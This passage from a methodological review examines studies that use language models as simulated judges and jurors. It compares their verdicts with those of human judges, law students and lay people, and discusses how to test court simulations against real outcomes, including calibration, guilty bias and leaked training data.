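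The researchers also told GPT-4o to take sympathy into account because real judges often do. The average difference fell to 18 points, but only because the model stopped following precedent. Sympathy still had no significant effect. In its explanations, GPT-4o often acknowledged Horvat's work for reconciliation and then dismissed it as irrelevant to his guilt.

In another set of prompts, the researchers asked GPT-4o to follow particular judicial philosophies. A formalist decides by legal rules alone, while a legal realist accepts that morality and policy also shape decisions. GPT-4o could distinguish between these philosophies. After reading a legal fable with five fictional judges, it predicted that two of them would free Horvat even though the precedent supported his conviction. But when told to adopt each philosophy itself, it upheld the conviction every time. As a realist, it used moral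 and policy arguments to defend the rule.

Sympathy had an effect under only one prompt, which asked GPT-4o to play a legal scholar and assess whether the trial court was right. Posner and Saran write that this prompt made GPT-4o more like a human judge, but the published effect is the opposite of the human one, because GPT-4o agreed with the conviction more often when the defendant was sympathetic. A prompt can therefore make a model sensitive to a defendant's character without making it respond as human judges do.

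The researchers then repeated the experiment with other models and randomness settings. In 12 of the 14 repetitions, the verdicts were closer to the students' than to the judges'. The two exceptions were runs of GPT-4.1.

Gemini 3 Pro was closer to the students than to the judges but far from both, differing from the students by 33 points on average and from the judges by 58 to 60. A hypothetical judge that always followed the precedent would differ from the students by about 35 points and from the judges by about 58, so Gemini 3 Pro was close to a pure rule-follower. GPT-4o, an older model, was much more like both groups.

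Llama 4 Scout favoured the sympathetic defendant at both settings, and GPT-4.1 did so at one. Posner and Saran suggest that these models responded to details that the summaries had removed for other models. That explanation is doubtful, because the sympathetic details were in the facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

### A car accident and 61 judges

Few judges have ever decided a war crimes appeal, so Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, repeated an experiment by Klerman and Spamann in which 61 US federal judges decided a more ordinary dispute. This time they used GPT-5, which could read the whole file word for word, so the comparison with people is cleaner.

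In the case, a passenger is severely injured while her friend is driving. A court has set her damages for pain, disfigurement and similar losses at $750,000. Kansas law limits such damages to $250,000 and Nebraska law does not, and the judge has to decide which applies. In versions set in Wyoming, a firm rule requires the law of the state where the accident happened. In versions set in South Dakota, a looser standard points to the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which Klerman and Spamann took to be the state where both people lived. The accident never happened in that state. Klerman and Spamann also made either the plaintiff or the defendant more sympathetic, for example by making one a paramedic and the other a drug dealer.

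In all 200 runs, 25 for each version, GPT-5 chose the law that the experimenters considered correct. The human judges did so 52 per cent of the time.

| Court | Accident in | More sympathetic party | Correct law | Judges who applied it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Dakota | Kansas | Plaintiff | Nebraska | 54% |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Defendant | Nebraska | 75% |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Plaintiff | Kansas | 18% |
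| South Dakota | Nebraska | Defendant | Kansas | 33% |
| Wyoming | Kansas | Plaintiff | Kansas | 33% |
| Wyoming | Kansas | Defendant | Kansas | 100% |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Plaintiff | Nebraska | 100% |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Defendant | Nebraska | 75% |

The judges seem to have disliked the limit on damages. They applied Kansas law in 31 per cent of decisions, although it was the correct choice in 46 per cent. Posner and Saran suggest that many judges thought it unjust to deny a badly injured person full compensation, whatever her character.

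They also question whether the judges were wrong. The South Dakota standard lets a court consider where the accident and the injury took place, and one judge reasoned that Kansas law should apply because the car rental, the crash and the medical treatment were all there. On average across the versions in the table, the judges applied the expected law 77 per cent of the time under the Wyoming rule and 45 per cent under the South Dakota standard. Much of the gap between the judges and GPT-5 therefore comes from the versions where the right answer is debatable.

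It is unclear from the data whether sympathy influenced these judges, although Posner and Saran report that it did not. Averaged across the versions, the judges applied the limit on damages 46 per cent of the time when the defendant was more sympathetic and 24 per cent when the plaintiff was. In the published regression, the difference is 21 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from −9 to 52. That range includes zero, but also an effect as large as the one in the war crimes appeal.

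Other models varied widely. Gemini 3 Pro applied the expected law every time, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 92 per cent of runs, and GPT-4o in 90 per cent. GPT-4.1 applied it in 50 per cent of runs, almost the same as the judges, but for a different reason. It always chose the law of the state where both people lived, whichever court it was supposed to be sitting in. GPT-4o and two Llama models tended to avoid the limit on damages, as the judges had. No model showed an effect of sympathy. Developers have since released stronger models than any of these.

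### Consequences for a simulated trial

If a lawyer used GPT-4o as the judge to test whether emphasizing a client's remorse helps, the simulation would probably show no benefit, and the lawyer might leave the remorse out. But the 31 human judges upheld the remorseful defendant's conviction far less often. A simulation with this kind of judge may understate how much sympathy sways real judges, though the human experiments are too small to show by how much.

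A model judge may exaggerate the value of a good precedent. A precedent favouring the defendant lowered GPT-4o's rate of upholding convictions by 22 points but had no detectable effect on the human judges. A judge like GPT-4o could therefore favour the "pedantic" advocate in Siedler's framework over the "charismatic" one for reasons that would not sway people.

A simulation with a strict model also misses disagreement among judges. GPT-5 gave the same answer in all 25 runs of each version, while the human judges split on six of the eight. The simulation would therefore not show a party's risk of losing before those judges. More runs would not help, because they sample the same model again rather than different judges.

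These experiments test only the judge, since every group read briefs the researchers had written. They do not show whether people and models respond alike when one advocate is better than the other. The two law graduates who rated arguments for Suttle and Lillis never decided a case, so their ratings do not show this either.

### Five hundred invented cases for model jurors

Wu used JuryBench to test whether a model responds differently when it plays a juror with a life history instead of a judge. GPT-5.4 wrote 500 criminal cases meant to be open to argument, and a practising lawyer reviewed them, flagging 67 for rewriting. Each case has two alternative defendants, one who fits a common stereotype and one who contradicts it, and each defendant makes a statement of about 15 sentences. The twelve juror profiles range from strongly conservative to strongly liberal.

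Each of 20 models played all twelve jurors and chose a verdict from a list of possible charges, once with the defendant's statement and once without it. A legal expert gave each charge a severity score between 0, for not guilty, and 15. If *s*₀ is the severity of a juror's verdict without the statement and *s*₁ the severity with it, the statement effect is

*SE* = *s*₀ − *s*₁

A positive number means that the statement helped the defendant. If a juror convicts someone of a crime with a severity of 8 without the statement and acquits with it, the effect is 8. Over *N* such comparisons, the success rate and the hurt rate are

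*SR* = (number with *SE* > 0) / *N*

*HR* = (number with *SE* < 0) / *N*

The average statement effect ranged from +0.55 for Gemini 3 Flash to −0.59 for Qwen3, and was negative for 15 of the 20 models. Success rates ranged from 5.9 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 18.7 per cent for Grok-4.3. Hurt rates ranged from 5.3 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash to 18.9 per cent for Qwen3. For every model, at least two-thirds of verdicts stayed the same.

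Wu did not measure how often a juror's verdict changes when the input stays the same. He kept the randomness of the output low where he could, but verdicts can vary even then. These random changes count as successes or hurts depending on their direction, so both rates are probably too high. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the statement apparently made 7.4 per cent of verdicts less severe and 7.0 per cent more severe, but random variation alone could produce figures like these. The average effect is more reliable because random changes in opposite directions tend to cancel out.

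In the runs with a statement, Wu told the juror to "especially consider" it, but removed this instruction from the other runs. The measured effect therefore combines the effect of the statement with that of the instruction.

The reported number of decisions does not match the design either. Twenty models, twelve jurors, two defendants and two conditions give 960 decisions per case, or 480,000 for 500 cases. Wu reports 432,000. That total would fit 18 models or 450 cases, but the paper lists results for 20 models and describes averages over 500 cases. The missing 10% of decisions may have a harmless explanation, such as unusable answers, but the gap would matter if they were concentrated in a few models or one condition.

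### The claim to echo human juries

Wu concludes that the results for model jurors resemble many findings about human ones. For example, he compares the 70 to 80 per cent of verdicts that typically stayed the same after the statement with a "famous rule" that around 80 per cent of jurors make up their minds after the opening remarks. He cites Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel's 1966 book *The American Jury* in support.

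The rule is a myth. Zeisel said that he and Kalven had never found it, and their method could hardly have shown it. According to *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, their study of criminal trials in the 1950s relied on questionnaires that judges answered. A judge can report the jury's verdict and the one he or she would have reached, but does not know when each juror decided.

The comparison would fail even if the rule were true, because the rule concerns jurors who decide before hearing the evidence, and Wu's jurors have all the evidence before their first verdict. Wu also describes the unchanged verdicts as "decision inertia", but a model that decides the case afresh has no earlier decision to hold on to, and its verdict may stay the same simply because the evidence does.

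Wu also found that model jurors were more lenient towards defendants whose background suited their own politics. This influenced them more consistently than the emotion or remorse in the statement. Research has found that human jurors can also favour people like themselves, so the resemblance seems plausible. But each juror's prompt included the line "Your role background may affect your decision," so it is hard to tell whether the models reproduced a human bias or followed the suggestion in the prompt.

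Matching people on the same cases is stronger evidence than resembling a pattern from earlier research, and Wu ran a small test of this kind. Twelve Americans without legal training read 25 of the more easily understood cases, chose a verdict, then read the defendant's statement and chose again. The table compares them with five of the models on the same cases.

| | Average statement effect | Less severe | More severe | No change |
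|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve people | −0.29 | 13.3% | 16.5% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.50 | 16.2% | 5.5% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −0.29 | 14.2% | 15.5% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.65 | 10.3% | 15.2% | 74.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.87 | 6.7% | 17.2% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3 | −0.92 | 11.0% | 21.7% | 67.3% |

How closely model jurors match human ones depends on the model. DeepSeek V4 Pro comes very close to people on every measure, though with 20 models, one was likely to come close by chance. Others differ a great deal. The statements hurt defendants about three times as much with Claude Opus 4.6 as with people, but helped defendants with Gemini 3 Flash.

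Even DeepSeek matched the people only on average, so it could have become harsher in the cases where they became more lenient. Wu does not report how often people and models reached the same verdict in the same case, or whether the statement moved them in the same direction. Those figures would be the most useful for choosing a model to stand in for jurors.

The human figures are also uncertain. If each person judged each case once, about 40 verdicts became less severe and 50 more severe. Ninety coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about a third of the time, so this experiment is not enough to conclude that statements hurt defendants. The people also remembered their first verdict, which may have made them reluctant to change it.

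Background was the strongest influence on the models, but the test could not measure its effect on people because nearly all twelve participants placed themselves near the political centre. Wu adds that people tend to overlook a defendant's background in a written survey, while models take it into account. If so, the models respond differently from people to background, which is exactly where they are supposed to resemble them. Wu presents the test as supporting evidence, not as a representative study of juries.

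### Three chatbots as a jury

In October 2025, the University of North Carolina staged a live mock trial with ChatGPT, Claude and Grok as the jury. Law students played the lawyers and witnesses, and the organisers converted their speech to text for the models. UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025) describes the case, in which a 17-year-old was accused of helping to rob a younger student by standing behind him in a threatening way.

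The three models discussed the case over several rounds. At first, ChatGPT leaned towards conviction, Claude favoured acquittal and Grok was torn. All three eventually voted not guilty, because they thought the evidence did not prove that the defendant shared the robber's intent. In the real juvenile case behind the trial, the judge convicted the defendant, and an appeal court upheld the conviction.

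This demonstration provides little evidence about how models compare with people. It was a single trial with actors as witnesses, and the law professor who wrote the case had been defence counsel in the real one, so the models and the judge did not hear the same evidence. The models also decided as a jury, whereas a judge decided the real case alone. Kalven and Zeisel found that juries acquitted when the judge would have convicted much more often than they convicted when the judge would have acquitted. A human jury might therefore have acquitted this defendant too. The organisers could have tested this by having a human jury hear the same mock trial.

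Some of the models reported a confidence of about 0.55 and called themselves undecided. In the panel discussion afterwards, a philosopher pointed out that a juror who is 55 per cent sure of guilt should vote to acquit. Researchers who ask simulated jurors for their confidence should also check that the jurors can identify the level of confidence a conviction requires.

Researchers can also compare the questions that model and human judges ask in appeals. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* simulates Supreme Court justices, and transcripts record what the real justices asked. A model that anticipates those questions could help lawyers practise. But justices also put hard questions to the side they favour, so realistic questions are not evidence that the model would vote as the justice did.

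### How realistic the human experiments are

Experiments with people also differ from real court cases. Holste and Spamann (2025) argue in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* that only fairly realistic experiments, particularly those with real judges, are likely to reveal how judges decide real cases. Most of the evidence they review shows that lay people behave very differently from judges in specifically legal tasks. In the war crimes experiment, even law students decided differently from judges, despite their legal training.

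Lay people are the right participants for studying juries, but the setting can still differ from a real trial. Wu's twelve participants read short written cases, decided alone, and knew that nobody would go to prison. A model could match these survey-style judgments perfectly and still not match a jury of strangers who have watched a witness cry and must agree on a verdict.

The judges in the experiments had less than an hour for a file whose trial judgment alone ran to about 164,000 words. They also had no clerks or colleagues to consult, which an appeal judge normally has. Some of their departures from the law may have been mistakes made in haste. Haste could not explain why they favoured the sympathetic defendant, unless it made them rely more on their impression of him.

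A useful next experiment would have people and models judge the same simulated trials. To compare charismatic and pedantic defences, for example, a researcher could have each participant read one transcript and give a verdict. With about 400 people, half for each style, the margin of error on the difference in acquittal rates would be roughly 10 percentage points, or somewhat more if the effect of style varies between cases. Several judge models would each decide the same transcripts more than once, to measure noise. If charisma raised the acquittal rate by 15 points among people but had no effect on a model, that model would be a poor choice for studying charisma, even if its verdicts looked sensible. A smaller group of people could then watch recorded versions and deliberate in juries of twelve, to show how much of the effect remains after discussion.

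## Comparing simulated verdicts with real court outcomes

A judge model's decisions could match those of people in an experiment and still fail to predict the decisions of real courts, where the records are longer and the consequences are serious. The direct test is to simulate cases that courts have decided and compare the results. But high agreement can be weak evidence of predictive ability, depending on which cases the researcher chose and how much information about them was in the model's training data.

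### What counts as a match

The simplest standard is that the simulation reaches the same verdict as the court. When the court passes a sentence, a researcher can instead check whether the simulated sentence is close to the real one. A prediction of 15 months when the court gave 12 is wrong but still useful to a lawyer.

A simulation can also give a probability, but testing it takes many cases. One real verdict couldn't show whether the simulated judge's 0.65 confidence in Doe's acquittal was right. If courts acquit in about 65 of every 100 cases where the model reports 0.65, the model is well calibrated.

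Calibration alone isn't enough. If courts convict 97 per cent of defendants, a model that gives every defendant a 97 per cent chance of conviction is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish between defendants. The Brier score is stricter because it squares the gap between each forecast and the outcome. A forecast of a 0.65 chance of acquittal receives a penalty of 0.35², or 0.12, if the court acquits and 0.65², or 0.42, if it convicts.

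Few court simulations report a tested probability. The judge's stated confidence is a poor substitute, since Chun and colleagues found that it did not match accuracy. Verdicts could instead be counted over repeated runs, but with a very consistent model this would give nearly every defendant a probability of 0 or 1, even if the real court was uncertain.

### SimCourt's sentences

Zhang and colleagues tested SimCourt on 200 Chinese criminal cases, five for each of 40 common charges, with DeepSeek-V3 in every role. They measured the relative error of each predicted prison term, which is the gap between the predicted and real terms divided by the real term. If the real term is 12 months and the prediction is 15, the error is 0.25.

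A prediction also counted as a "hit" whenever it fell in the same statutory sentencing range as the real term. This is a lenient measure. If the range runs up to three years, a prediction of 30 months is a hit even when the court gave six months, a relative error of 4. Llama-3-8B, a small and now very old model that predicted sentences without a hearing, scored hits in 84.5 per cent of cases despite an average relative error of 1.403.

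For probation and fines, the researchers checked whether SimCourt correctly predicted that the court would impose the penalty, and then how far the predicted length or amount was from the real one. The table compares the full system with a version that has no simulated hearing.

| Measure | With hearing | Without hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Prison term, relative error | 0.350 | 0.413 |
| Prison term, hits | 88.0% | 87.0% |
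| Probation, correct yes or no | 73.0% | 50.5% |
| Probation, relative error | 0.410 | 0.443 |
| Fine, correct yes or no | 83.5% | 68.0% |
| Fine, relative error | 0.770 | 0.937 |

The hearing clearly helped with the yes-or-no questions, where the margins of error on the differences are 8 or 9 percentage points. The difference in hits is only two cases. The 0.063 improvement in prison terms has a margin of error of about 0.08 if the two sets of results are treated as separate samples. A case-by-case comparison would be more precise, but Zhang and colleagues do not report one.

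The 73 per cent accuracy for probation is hard to judge because the paper does not give the share of defendants who received it. If 73 per cent of defendants did not receive probation, a model that always answered "no" would be equally accurate.

The benefit may also come more from preparation than from argument. Before the hearing, each agent except the stenographer looks up statutes and similar cases and plans a strategy. When the researchers removed the strategies but kept the hearing, accuracy on fines fell to 67.5 per cent and the error in prison terms rose to 0.424, about the same as with no hearing. Only accuracy on probation kept most of its gain, at 66.0 per cent.

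Another Chinese simulation had mixed results. *Multimodal Multi-Agent Empowered Legal Judgment Prediction* (Kang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a trial with several judges, a defendant and a defence counsel who can appeal, but no prosecutor. With GPT-4o, the simulated trial raised accuracy on the charge from 77.3 to 88.2 per cent and on the prison-term category from 30.3 to 40.9 per cent. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a much smaller model, accuracy rose by about one point on the charge and fell by about two on the prison-term category. Developers have since released stronger models.

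None of SimCourt's measures tests whether the model can tell the guilty from the innocent. In both example trials Zhang and colleagues publish, the defendant had admitted the offence. The results are therefore evidence about sentencing and do not show that a simulated hearing can predict an acquittal.

### What legal experts preferred

Zhang and colleagues also had three legally qualified annotators compare 20 simulated trials with transcripts of the real trials of the same cases. The annotators saw each pair in random order and judged 30 aspects of the participants' conduct. A majority preferred the simulated judge's overall performance in 95 per cent of cases, and the simulated prosecutor's and defence lawyer's in all of them.

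The simulation did worst on the lawfulness of the prosecutor's questions. Even there, the annotators preferred it in 40 per cent of cases and the real trial in 15 per cent, and the rest were draws. In one example, the simulated prosecutor asked leading questions. The real judge had the defendant check a signed statement, a step the simulated judge left out.

These ratings measure the quality of what the participants said, which can be high even when the sentence is wrong. The comparison also favours the models, because they wrote their speeches, whereas the real lawyers spoke aloud. Annotators could probably often tell which transcripts came from the models.

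A fuller argument isn't always better advocacy. In a firearms case, the real defence lawyer accepted the prosecution's recommended sentence of ten months and asked for probation. The simulated lawyer called ten months too harsh and argued for no more than six. Zhang and colleagues present the simulated defence as the stronger one, but the real lawyer may have had a good reason to cooperate with the prosecution that would not appear in a transcript.

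### A civil court scored by another model

Civil judgments are harder to compare, since they can involve several parties, shared liability and different remedies. Chen and colleagues simulated 100 Chinese civil cases and had a language model, Kimi-K2.5, score each simulated judgment against the real one. The conclusion counted for 35 per cent of the score, the amounts of money for 25 and the allocation of liability for 20. The legal basis and the handling of multiple parties or claims counted for 10 each.

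| Judge model | Judgment from the facts alone | Judgment after a simulated trial |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.11 | 5.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.68 | 5.03 |
| GLM-5 | 4.98 | 5.31 |

The scores rose with all three judges, but they don't measure how often the simulation picked the right winner. With Kimi-K2.5 as the judge, the score for the conclusion fell from 5.31 to 5.25. In that case, Kimi-K2.5 was scoring its own judgments, so self-preference may have raised both totals.

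The simulated trial had advantages besides the argument, including a tool for looking up statutes. In a separate test on 30 cases, removing that tool lowered the total from 5.47 to 5.09. That drop is larger than any gain in the table, so access to statutes could account for much of the improvement.

The simulated judge also received the facts that the real court had established. Without them, the total in the 30-case test fell to 4.95. A lawyer preparing for trial would not have those facts, so the main results are weak evidence of how well the simulation would forecast a pending case.

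Strengthening the plaintiff's advocate raised the total score from 5.47 to 5.82, while strengthening the defendant's lowered it to 4.91. Chen and colleagues suggest that a clearer plaintiff helps the judge organise the claims and remedies. But if most of the real plaintiffs won, anything that pushed the judge towards plaintiffs would also raise the score, even if it made the judge less fair. Reporting scores separately for cases won by plaintiffs and by defendants would help distinguish these explanations.

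### Why models lean towards guilt

The same problem is more serious in criminal cases, where convictions greatly outnumber acquittals in most published data. Jeong and Lee call the result "guilty bias" and trace it to finished judgments, which are slanted towards the prosecution. Models learn from many of these judgments, nearly all of which end in conviction, so a model that reads a new one may treat the prosecution's allegations as settled facts.

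Their system, OBJECTION, tries to correct this without further training. One model plays both judge and defence lawyer, and it works through three questions that courts in countries such as Germany and South Korea use:

- Offence: does the act meet the legal definition of the crime?
- Unlawfulness: was the act justified, for example as self-defence?
- Culpability: was the defendant responsible, given factors such as age and mental illness?

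At each step the judge gives a provisional answer, the lawyer challenges it and the judge decides again. The judge may accept only points that fit the facts. At the first step, the model also sorts the facts into who acted, against whom, what they did and what they intended, so that the lawyer has something definite to challenge. A decision for the defendant at any step ends the case in an acquittal.

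Jeong and Lee illustrate the process with a real case. A 76-year-old man who had lost money in a card game came back with a knife, threatened to kill the defendant and stabbed at him. After someone took the knife away, the defendant pinned the man down with a knee on his neck for about ten minutes, calling the police twice, and the man died.

At the second step, the judge model rejected self-defence, reasoning that the danger had ended once the man lost the knife. The lawyer replied that the man was still struggling and making threats, and that the restraint lasted ten minutes because the police took that long to arrive. The judge then accepted self-defence. The lawyer's reply drew attention to facts that the judge had given too little weight, and added no new ones.

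### The test on Korean judgments

The test with real acquittals used 3,412 Korean judgments, of which 2,121 were acquittals and 1,291 were convictions. The table compares the Qwen-2.5-7B results with and without the lawyer to those of two other methods that use the same model.

| Method | False guilty rate | Guilty defendants acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on invented acquittals | 82.93% | 50.12% |
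| Three steps, no lawyer | 84.49% | 9.99% |
| Group debate | 42.95% | 5.34% |
| Three steps with lawyer | 16.69% | 31.29% |

Jeong and Lee emphasise the fall from 82.93 per cent with the trained model to 16.69 per cent with the defence lawyer. But the trained model is a poor baseline. It convicted only about half of the defendants the court had convicted, so it was more likely to convict those the court had acquitted. Its training cases included real ones that a language model had rewritten to make the defendant innocent. Jeong and Lee think the trained model learned to look for the obvious clues in these stories, which real acquittals lack.

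The group debate is a better comparison. In this earlier method, several copies of a model discuss the case, and none of them has to defend the accused. If the success rates for acquitted and guilty defendants count equally, the debate scores 75.9 per cent and the method with a lawyer scores 76.0. The method with a lawyer produced far fewer wrongful convictions than the debate but far more wrongful acquittals.

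Some of the wrongful acquittals look like simple mistakes. Of the 404 guilty defendants whom the system cleared, 370 were acquitted at the first step. In roughly 68 per cent of those cases, the model's final label was that the offence was not established, even though its reasoning had reached the opposite conclusion. Checking for such contradictions might prevent about 250 of the errors. It might also remove some correct acquittals, since the same fault could have produced the right answer by accident. Jeong and Lee do not report how often that happened.

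The large improvement also depends on the model. The false guilty rate on the Korean cases fell only slightly with GPT-4.1-mini, from 59.71 to 58.46 per cent, but fell from 76.75 to 61.95 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both models are more capable than Qwen-2.5-7B, though developers have since released much stronger ones.

The Korean cases are not a typical sample of trials, because the researchers found the acquittals by searching for phrases such as "self-defence" and "lack of proof", then added convictions for comparison. A model that acquitted everyone would be right in 62 per cent of these cases, but it would be wrong nearly every time in most criminal courts.

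### How raw agreement can reward bias

Jeong and Lee's main ablation, which tested the system with and without some of its parts, used Chinese cases. Half the defendants were guilty, and the other half had their cases rewritten to make them innocent. Adding the lawyer cut the share of innocent defendants found guilty from 53.2 to 10.7 per cent, but raised the share of guilty defendants acquitted from 3.9 to 33.9 per cent.

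The table applies these error rates to a hypothetical court with 970 guilty defendants and 30 innocent ones. It also includes a judge that convicts everyone without reading the case.

| Judge | Innocent people convicted | Guilty people acquitted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "guilty" | 30 | 0 | 97.0% |
| Without the lawyer | 16 | 38 | 94.6% |
| With the lawyer | 3 | 329 | 66.8% |

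The judge that always convicts, regardless of the evidence, agrees most often with the real verdicts. The judge with the lawyer agrees least often, even though it protects innocent people best. A researcher who reported only agreement would therefore choose the most biased judge. Averaging the success rates for guilty and innocent defendants reverses the order, giving 50.0 per cent for the judge that always convicts, 71.4 for the judge without the lawyer and 77.7 for the judge with it.

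That average also doesn't show how many people are affected. In this example, the lawyer saves about 13 innocent people from conviction and frees an additional 291 guilty people, or about 23 for each innocent person saved. Jeong and Lee begin their paper with the maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. With these error rates, the lawyer would meet that standard only if at least 7 per cent of defendants were innocent.

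Jeong and Lee defend the trade-off by arguing that a court can correct a false acquittal but cannot undo a false conviction. That depends on the legal system, since in the United States the prosecution generally cannot appeal an acquittal.

They also describe the lawyer as "a counterweight rather than a reasoning enhancer", meaning that it makes the judge less ready to convict but no better at telling guilt from innocence. Their evidence is that, in a second set of Chinese cases, removing only the lawyer from the finished system raised the false guilty rate from 23.2 to 38.8 per cent and cut wrongful acquittals from 21.6 to 2.0 per cent. Overall accuracy was slightly better without the lawyer.

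The same experiment on the first set of cases gave a different result. Removing only the lawyer raised the false guilty rate from 10.7 to 27.9 per cent and the wrongful acquittal rate from 33.9 to 37.1 per cent, so the lawyer reduced both kinds of error there. Wrongful acquittals were just as common without the lawyer, which suggests that most of those in the main ablation came from other parts of the system. Jeong and Lee do not explain why their two versions without a lawyer behave so differently.

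### Cases the model may already know

A model that has read about a case can give the right verdict from memory. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found in early experiments that models had memorised decisions of the European Court of Human Rights, especially much-discussed ones. The study switched to 30 recent cases, but the tested model's training data ran to the end of August 2025, later than some of those cases. *ChJGBench* (2026), a test of how well models write Chinese judgments, removed duplicate documents but could not rule out that the models had seen the cases, particularly where the developer keeps the model private.

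SimCourt only partly prevents its agents from drawing on the real judgments. Zhang and colleagues made sure that the agents' search tool did not contain the test cases, but DeepSeek-V3 could still reproduce any judgments that were in its training data. The comparison between trials with and without a hearing is less vulnerable to this problem than the accuracy figures, because the same model could reproduce the same judgments in both conditions.

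Using later cases is a better safeguard. *VERDICT* (2026), a system in which teams of agents predict Chinese judgments, includes a test set of cases decided after 1 January 2025, which is after its models were trained. The safeguard may fail with newer models, because the training data of a model trained in 2026 may include the same judgments.

A model's memory of what happened may matter less in law than in some other fields. In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) had Qwen3.5-35B predict the results of 100 US Supreme Court cases as if the Court had heard argument but not yet ruled. They scored each forecast as 1 minus the squared error. The model scored 0.815 when the prompt told it to ignore later events, and 0.813 when it also checked its own answer for information from after the cutoff. On a task about share prices during the Covid-19 pandemic, the same check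 lowered performance from 0.704 to 0.602, because much of the model's apparent skill had come from knowing about the pandemic.

This is encouraging but not conclusive. The method checks the model's written reasons for leaked information, so it would miss cases where the model had memorised the result but gave other reasons for its answer. The score of 0.815 is also not far above what constant guesses would earn. Answering 50 per cent every time would score 0.75, and if the party bringing the appeal won 70 of the 100 cases, answering 70 per cent every time would score 0.79.

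Records written after the verdict can also give away the result. Watson and colleagues cite an experiment on the European Court of Human Rights in which predictions became less accurate when researchers replaced material from judgments with documents from before the decision. They point out that the earlier documents may also lack information the court later relied on, so leaked results may not explain the whole drop.

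### Cases that never reach a verdict

Most disputes end without a published judgment, which is one reason Posner and Saran chose a controlled experiment over real cases. When the likely result is obvious to both sides, they have good reason to settle and save the cost of a trial, so the cases that go to court tend to be closer than those that settle.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 disputes, 900 are clear and settle, and 100 are close and go to trial. A model that would be right in 95 per cent of the clear disputes and 60 per cent of the close ones would score 60 per cent on the court's judgments but 91.5 per cent on all the disputes. The lower figure matters to a lawyer whose case is going to trial. The higher one is closer to what a lawyer would want to know when a client first comes in, but nobody can check it against verdicts because the settled cases have none.

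Guilty pleas can inflate a model's score. Where courts still hear and publish cases in which the defendant has confessed, a collection of judgments may contain many convictions that nobody disputed. A model can score well on these without weighing any conflicting evidence, so researchers should report results separately for contested and uncontested cases.

Public databases may also leave out some judgments, a limitation that *ChJGBench* acknowledges. If courts withhold certain kinds of case, a simulation could match the published verdicts well but not the unpublished ones.

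### Verdicts that may be wrong

Scoring simulated verdicts by how often they match real ones rewards a model for reproducing a wrongful conviction and penalizes it for acquitting the same defendant because evidence is missing. This method is correct for testing how well a model forecasts court decisions. A researcher who wants to find out who was guilty needs evidence beyond the verdict, such as a later exoneration.

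Even the official outcome can change on appeal. The war crimes experiment that Posner and Saran repeated is based on the case of Momčilo Perišić, whom an international tribunal convicted in 2011. Its appeal judges overturned the conviction in 2013 because the prosecution had not proved that he directed his help specifically at the crimes. In another case the following year, the tribunal's appeal judges held that the law does not require such proof. A simulation that convicted Perišić would match the 2011 trial judgment but not the final one, so researchers should decide in advance which court's decision to use for the comparison.

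### Designing a sound test

A sound test would use cases that courts decided after the model's training ended, and case records that nobody could change after the verdict. It would include acquittals and compare the simulated trials' verdicts with those the same model reaches from the same records without a debate. None of the main simulations meets all four conditions.

| Study | Cases later than training | Record from before the verdict | Acquittals | Same model without a trial |
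|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (SimCourt) | Not ensured | Reconstructed | Guilt not tested | Yes |
| Kang and colleagues | Not ensured | No | Guilt not tested | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues (civil) | Not ensured | Partly | Not applicable | Yes, but with less information |
| Jeong and Lee | Not ensured | No | Yes | Yes |

*VERDICT* meets the first condition, but its cases come from published judgments. The closest work concerns the US Supreme Court, where the written arguments and transcripts are public before the ruling. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case argued in the term that began in October 2025. The four models came out before the term began, so their original training data could not have included the rulings. The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well,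 but Stillwell and Harrington concluded that conventional measures overstated the models' performance.

Other forecasts of the Court also lack a simulated debate. Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, trained a model on 15 years of Supreme Court material and tested it on the term that began in October 2024. The model correctly predicted 82 per cent of case outcomes and 74 per cent of individual justices' votes. Good Judgment Open's *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge*, run with The Economist, invited people to compete with language models at predicting several cases from the following term. Collecting forecasts before a ruling is the surest protection against leaked outcomes. No study published by early December 2026 appears to have done this while also testing a simulated debate against a control without one.

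Such a study would be fairly easy to add to an existing forecasting project. Before each ruling, the researcher would save the public record and give it to one fixed version of a model. The model would forecast the ruling with and without advocates arguing the case first, using the same record and search tools in both conditions. The condition without advocates should use a similar amount of computation, for instance by taking the majority of several answers, because a debate lets the model process the case many more times. A baseline that always predicts the more common winner would show whether either condition is useful.

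The number of cases is a bigger obstacle. Suppose the debate corrects 8 per cent of the model's forecasts and spoils 4 per cent, for a net gain of 4 points. Using the same standards as for Siedler's win rates, the number of cases needed is about

7.85 × (0.08 + 0.04) / 0.04² ≈ 590

The Supreme Court hears about 60 argued cases a year, so the test would take roughly ten years. Lower courts decide far more cases, but the researcher would need access to the indictments, pleadings and evidence before trial.

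Criminal cases pose a further difficulty because acquittals can be rare. If 3 per cent of defendants are acquitted, 590 cases would include only about 18 acquittals, and the margin of error on the share of acquitted defendants the simulation wrongly finds guilty could be as high as 23 percentage points. The researcher could save the records of a much larger number of pending cases, wait for the verdicts, and then run the simulation on 300 cases that ended in acquittal and 300 that ended in conviction. That would reduce the margin on the error rate for each group to 6 points or less. Weighting the two rates by the real shares of acquittals and convictions would give the accuracy to expect in that court.
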